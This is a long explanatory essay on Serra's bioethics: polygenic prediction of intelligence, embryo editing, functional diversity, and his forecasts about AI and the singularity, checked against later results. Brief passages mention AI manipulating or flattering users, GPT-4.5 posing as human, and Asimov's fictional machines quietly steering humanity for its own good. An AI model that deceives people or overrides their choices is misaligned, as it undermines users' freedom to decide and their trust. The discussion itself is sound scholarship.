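Serra also doubts that gene editing for enhancement would work. He asks which genes anyone should change to make a person more intelligent. He cites *The new genetics of intelligence* (Plomin and von Stumm, 2018), which reported that the DNA differences identified by then accounted for 20% of the 50% heritability of intelligence. Heritability is the share of the variation between people in a population that is associated with genetic differences, so the known variants explained about 10% of the variation in intelligence.

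Serra reports the figure correctly, but in 2019 he attributed it to about 50 genes, which cannot be right. Lin and Plomin (2025), in *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, put the largest effect of any single variant below 0.05% of the variation, so fifty variants of that size would explain less than 2.5%. The higher figures come from polygenic scores, which add up thousands of tiny effects. According to *The distance between genotype and human intelligence is long*, a typical variant explains 0.01% to 0.02%, so reaching 10% would take 500 to 1,000 of them.

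The scores have improved since Serra wrote. Lin and Plomin followed about 10,000 white British children from infancy and found that their score predicted very little in infancy but 12% of the variation by early adulthood. It predicted 15% of a common factor calculated from tests at different ages. *Within-family validation of a new polygenic predictor of general cognitive ability* gives 16.4% for fluid intelligence in the UK Biobank, a large British health database. That score is part of a commercial product, and its makers have not fully disclosed how they built it. If heritability is still 50%, the best scores now capture between a quarter and a third of it, up from a fifth in 2018.

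A score's predictions may also partly reflect the families people grow up in. In *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*, Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025) compared siblings with each other and with unrelated people to separate family influences from genetic ones.

Serra's conclusion that editing for intelligence would guarantee nothing still holds, but the practical obstacles are a better reason for it than the percentage. Researchers would have to find out which variants cause differences in intelligence, then change hundreds of them in one embryo without doing harm. The percentage measures how well a score predicts differences among people alive today. It doesn't limit what editing could do, because an editor might combine more favourable variants than any living person has.

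Parents who select the embryo with the highest score change no DNA, so they avoid the mosaicism and off-target cuts that editing can cause. Most of Serra's scientific case therefore does not apply to embryo selection, which companies already sell, but his argument from disability still does.

### Functional diversity

The term "functional diversity" came from Javier Romañach, who became tetraplegic after an accident, and Manuel Lobato. They objected to words such as "disabled", which define people by what they lack. *Corporalidad, tecnología y deseo de salvación* (2024) links the term to a rejection of the medical approach to disability, which critics said imposed an ideal body and tried to make everyone normal. Serra adopts the term in *Singulares* and makes it central to the *Mètode* article.

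Serra starts with the people genome editing would affect first, those with inherited conditions. Some would accept treatment and others would not, and many feel threatened by the way scientists talk about them. Serra points out that parents and doctors already discard embryos and end pregnancies because of disability. He argues that this increases the stigma for people living with the same conditions, including deaf people and people with Down syndrome. He therefore wants people with functional diversity to have a guaranteed place on ethics and policy panels. He cites the disability movement's slogan "nothing about us without us" and the sociologist Tom Shakespeare, who has achondroplasia, a form of dwarfism.

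Serra then extends the argument to everyone. He agrees with Romañach and Agustina Palacios that there is no such thing as normality, only people with different abilities. Whether a difference counts as a disability depends partly on what other people can do. If most people had enhanced memories, an ordinary memory would become a handicap. Serra quotes Trijsje Franssen's analysis of Harris, who defines disability as a "harmed condition" compared with possible alternatives. Franssen argues that this definition would make people without enhancements disabled, and parents who did not enhance their children guilty of harming them. Serra foresees a society of "valid" posthumans and "invalid" subhumans.

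This is his most original argument against enhancement, and it does not depend on predictions about new species. It applies even if enhancement is safe, and in part even if it is free, because people who refused would still fall behind. Harris could accept most of it, though. He would say that if an enhancement does people good, withholding it harms them, so it should be offered widely. Illiteracy, for example, became a serious disadvantage once most people could read, and governments responded with schools. Serra's best answer is that a programme to design better humans invites people to regard others as a lower kind of human being, which the literate did not need to do.

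The argument also makes Serra's own distinction between therapy and enhancement harder to defend. Therapy usually means bringing someone back to normal, so if there is no normal human body, it is hard to say where therapy ends. Serra could keep both ideas by letting patients decide what counts as a harm to them. This would fit his demand for places on panels, but it would not work for embryos, because they cannot be asked.

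### Heritable editing in 2025 and 2026

Current law still largely matches Serra's position. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention, which Spain has ratified, permits changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if the aim is not to alter the genome of descendants. China made it a crime in 2021 to implant edited human embryos. In the United States, Congress has used its annual spending laws since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering trials involving such embryos.

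In May 2025 three organisations for cell and gene therapy, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The same month, doctors in Philadelphia reported treating a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene-editing therapy designed for him alone. It targeted his liver cells and was not meant to affect his future children, so it is the kind of use Serra supports.

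Commercial interest in embryos is growing all the same. In October 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be safe enough to prevent disease. In *Nature* in January 2025, Savulescu, the geneticist Peter Visscher and two colleagues calculated that editing a fairly small number of variants could greatly reduce the risk of common illnesses such as heart disease and diabetes. They expected such editing to become feasible within three decades.

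## What has Serra said about artificial intelligence and the singularity?

Serra has said little about artificial intelligence (AI) in his own name. In 2019 and 2022, he wrote that machines able to surpass people were still far off, relying on Ramón López de Mántaras, the AI researcher who had spoken at his Santander course. That forecast has held up poorly, but his concerns about freedom and power have held up better, partly because most of them never depended on it.

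### His statements from 2015 to 2022

In the introduction to their first book, Cortina and Serra mention AI only in passing, as something society was beginning to interact with. Serra's first substantial remarks on it come from a joint interview in El Mundo in November 2015, *La tecnología nos hará inmortales*. The newspaper attributes each remark to one of the two men.

When asked to imagine an internet built into the human body, Serra said it would be "the end of the culture of effort" (translated), because people could get all their knowledge from it. He saw some benefit in this, since the brain could turn to finding new answers and learning new skills. But he wanted a guarantee that people would keep their capacity to deliberate, so that they could still make free decisions. He also wanted children to keep learning to write with pencil and paper.

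In *El País* in 2016, Cortina and Serra described the transhumanist hope that growing computing power will produce an AI, perhaps even a conscious one, with which people could merge. They called projects for "cybernetic immortality" utopian. In the epilogue to *Humanidad∞*, also from 2016, they wrote that machines might soon pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince a judge that it is human. They expected upheaval in democracy and the labour market. They considered "strong" AI still distant, but worrying because of what it could mean for future generations. They did not say whether "strong" meant a machine with general abilities or one with a mind.

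Serra wrote the later statements alone. In a summary of his 2017 talk for the Fundació Casa de Misericòrdia de Barcelona, he listed robotics and AI among the technologies that would produce a world "unimaginable now" (translated) within a few decades. This comes close to the usual definition of the singularity, although he did not mention machines becoming more intelligent than people. In the same paragraph, he accused transhumanists of exaggerated techno-optimism.

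In his 2019 article for Quadern de les idees, Serra wrote that we are still far from copying a human brain into non-biological material or having general AI that surpasses us, "if we ever get there" (translated). He suggested that transhumanists set dates such as 2045 out of unlimited faith in technology, an unsatisfied desire for transcendence, or plain fear of suffering and death. Such motives might explain why someone believes a date without showing that the date is wrong.

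In *Mètode* in 2022, Serra again wrote that both achievements were far off, but he no longer added "if we ever get there". The journal had received the article in March 2021, twenty months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He thought some of Kurzweil's ideas might be "unrealistic or exaggerated", but also that technology was bringing about a world that had been almost unthinkable a few decades earlier.

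The same article mentions the open letter that the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale dangers from technology, circulated in January 2015, and then gives Serra's most orderly list of AI risks. His short-term concerns are self-driving cars and drones, lethal autonomous weapons, privacy, and the effect of AI and robots on jobs. His long-term concern is an existential risk to humanity from artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. He doesn't say how likely he thinks this is.

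### A doubtful list of supporters

One passage in the 2015 interview needs correcting. According to El Mundo, Serra named seven people who supported designing a "friendly artificial intelligence" (translated) that would follow Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics: Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Paul Allen, Jeff Hawkins, John Holland, Jaron Lanier and Gordon Moore. Hawking and Musk had both warned publicly about AI and signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, so including them is reasonable, at least on safety.

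The other five are better known as doubters of the singularity. Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, wrote a 2011 article with Mark Greaves called "The Singularity Isn't Near". An archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* lists Hawkins, Holland, Lanier and Moore, in the same order, among those who dispute that the singularity is plausible. The sentence just before that list is about research on friendly AI, so somebody probably combined the two.

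A person can doubt the singularity and still want AI to be safe, so the list could happen to be correct, but it is not good evidence of what these people supported. The passage is a paraphrase, so the mistake may be the journalist's. The article also dates Kurzweil's singularity to 2024, whereas Serra's own texts give 2045.

### What Asimov's laws can and cannot do

Asimov, a science-fiction writer, set out his three laws in the story "Runaround" (1942). A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the first two.

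The laws give designers a sensible starting point by putting human safety first, then obedience, then the machine's survival. But they don't define harm. A surgeon injures a patient to cure them, and a robot would need a good deal of judgement to tell this from an assault. They also don't specify how to make a machine follow them. Asimov based many of his plots on these gaps. In "Runaround", a robot circles a pool of selenium because a weakly worded order and a strong instinct for self-preservation cancel each other out.

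At the 2017 study day where Serra spoke, the physicist and philosopher Dominique Lambert raised a further problem with any such set of rules. He cited Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation which implies that no general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour will have a given property. Lambert concluded that it would be very hard to guarantee that an autonomous robot will behave well in a new environment. Engineers can still prove that particular programs have certain properties, and they do so for some aircraft and railway software, but nobody has proved that a large AI model will never harm anyone.

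Taken literally, Asimov's first law could also take away the freedom to decide that Serra wanted people to keep. A robot that may not allow harm "through inaction" has a reason to overrule people who make dangerous choices. Asimov recognized this problem in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which machines that manage the world economy quietly steer humanity for its own good.

The researchers who developed the idea of friendly AI did not want Asimov's laws either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, proposed giving a machine benevolent goals, and in 2004 his institute ran a website called "3 Laws Unsafe".

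### López de Mántaras on common sense and versatility

Serra takes his scepticism about general AI from the researcher López de Mántaras. When he expressed it in 2019, he linked to an article by López de Mántaras, and in 2022 he cited López de Mántaras's chapter in *Humanidad∞*. The two had divided the work similarly in Temes d'Avui (2017), where López de Mántaras opened the issue with the present and future of AI and Serra closed the main section with bioethics. It was reasonable for a biologist to rely on López de Mántaras, but he was only one authority, and Serra gave no argument of his own.

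López de Mántaras set out the case in English in *Towards artificial intelligence* (2018). He argued that human intelligence is general, so a person who plays chess can use some of that knowledge to learn draughts, whereas a master-level chess program can't play draughts at all. He thought machines lacked this generality because they lacked common sense, which people acquire by living in the world with a body. As an example, he said in his 2017 talk that if someone sticks a needle into an apple and pulls it out, everybody knows the hole is in the apple. There are too many such facts to type into a computer, so a machine would have to learn them, and he said nobody knew how to make a machine do that.

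Serra distinguished general AI from strong AI, which would have a real mind, and accepted that a machine might have general abilities without one. He also made a weaker argument, that artificial neural networks leave out the glial cells, which he put at 90% of the cells in the brain, so he saw "little foundation" for predicting a singularity within twenty years. This omission matters much less for building a machine that does what a brain does than for copying a brain.

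### The forecasts at the end of 2026

Cortina and Serra were right that machines might soon pass the Turing test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego reported an experiment with 284 participants, who were students and paid online volunteers. In each round, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, judges took it for the human 73% of the time. The figure was 56% for Meta's Llama 3.1 with the same instructions, and 23% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s.

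Without the persona instructions, GPT-4.5's score fell to 36%. The result shows that a machine can imitate a person in a short chat, which is enough to raise problems of fraud and deception, but it doesn't show that the machine has a mind. Lambert had said in 2017 that even perfect imitation of behaviour does not make two agents identical. The journalist Javier Sampedro, whose article appeared beside Cortina and Serra's in *El País*, wrote that hardly anyone still believed in the test as a measure of intelligence.

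Serra's forecast has fared much worse on general problem-solving. The evidence against it was already strong by July 2025, when Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for secondary-school students. The contest's graders gave it 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. An experimental OpenAI model reached the same score, according to former medallists who graded its answers for the company.

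Results on reasoning tests are more direct evidence of versatility. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced one such test, ARC-AGI, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, and the system must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the test's spending limit and 87.5% with far more computing power.

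López de Mántaras's examples have also dated. In 2017 he showed Google's translator confusing an electrician who "is working" with a telephone that "is working", and an image system that mistook a child's toothbrush for a baseball bat. Current models rarely make such mistakes, and a single model can translate, describe pictures, write software and explain the rules of draughts. He had expected machines to translate and see as well as we do only once they had common sense. Either they have learned a good deal of it, mostly from text and images, or the tasks needed less of it than he thought.

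López de Mántaras has not changed his mind. In *¿Es realmente inteligente la Inteligencia Artificial?* (2024), he still classed current AI as specific and put a question mark after general AI as a thing of the future. In a lecture abstract, *¿És realment intel·ligent la Intel·ligència Artificial?* (2026), he borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's phrase "abilities without comprehension" (translated) and insists that understanding the world requires a body. He may be right about comprehension, which test scores can't settle. But Serra's forecast was about general AI surpassing us, which depends on abilities. Machines already surpass most people at many intellectual tasks, so Serra's "far off" was a poor guide to the five years after he wrote it.

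Serra is still right that copying a brain is a remote prospect. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Besides the wiring, a working copy would need to reproduce how strongly the cells affect one another and how those effects change with experience. Serra put brain copying and general AI in one sentence as though they were similarly remote, but engineers have made great progress on general AI without copying a brain.

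Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is nineteen years away. Progress in AI since 2022 makes his expectation of superhuman machines more credible than Serra allowed, but it provides little evidence about whether people will merge with them.

### Concerns that do not depend on the forecasts

Serra's worry about effort now applies even without an internet inside the body. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested a similar concern in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), with nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse than them on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely removed the harm. So Serra had a point about effort, but the tool's design matters a great deal.

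Free deliberation is a similar case. Serra was thinking of devices that act on the brain, but a program can also influence decisions through conversation, by flattering or misleading people. López de Mántaras lists manipulation and disinformation among the present dangers of AI, and a machine can do both without understanding what it writes.

Serra's concern about unequal power depends even less on predictions. In his speech at La Pedrera, he warned of oligarchies in any future, "of posthumans or not" (translated). He did not mention AI, but the warning applies naturally to it, since a few very rich companies own the most powerful systems. Those companies could gain great economic and political influence whether or not their systems ever become conscious or merge with humans.

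The existential risk on his 2022 list, by contrast, does depend on how capable machines become. If general AI arrives sooner than Serra expected, this concern becomes more urgent because there is less time to prepare.

His call for public debate does not depend on a particular timetable. In 2017 he proposed that the whole of society, and especially the communities most affected, should share in decisions about emerging technologies. He made no further proposals for AI. He says what should happen before anyone goes ahead with germline editing, but has set no comparable conditions for building or releasing an AI system. López de Mántaras, whose forecasts he adopted, also asks for stricter regulation.
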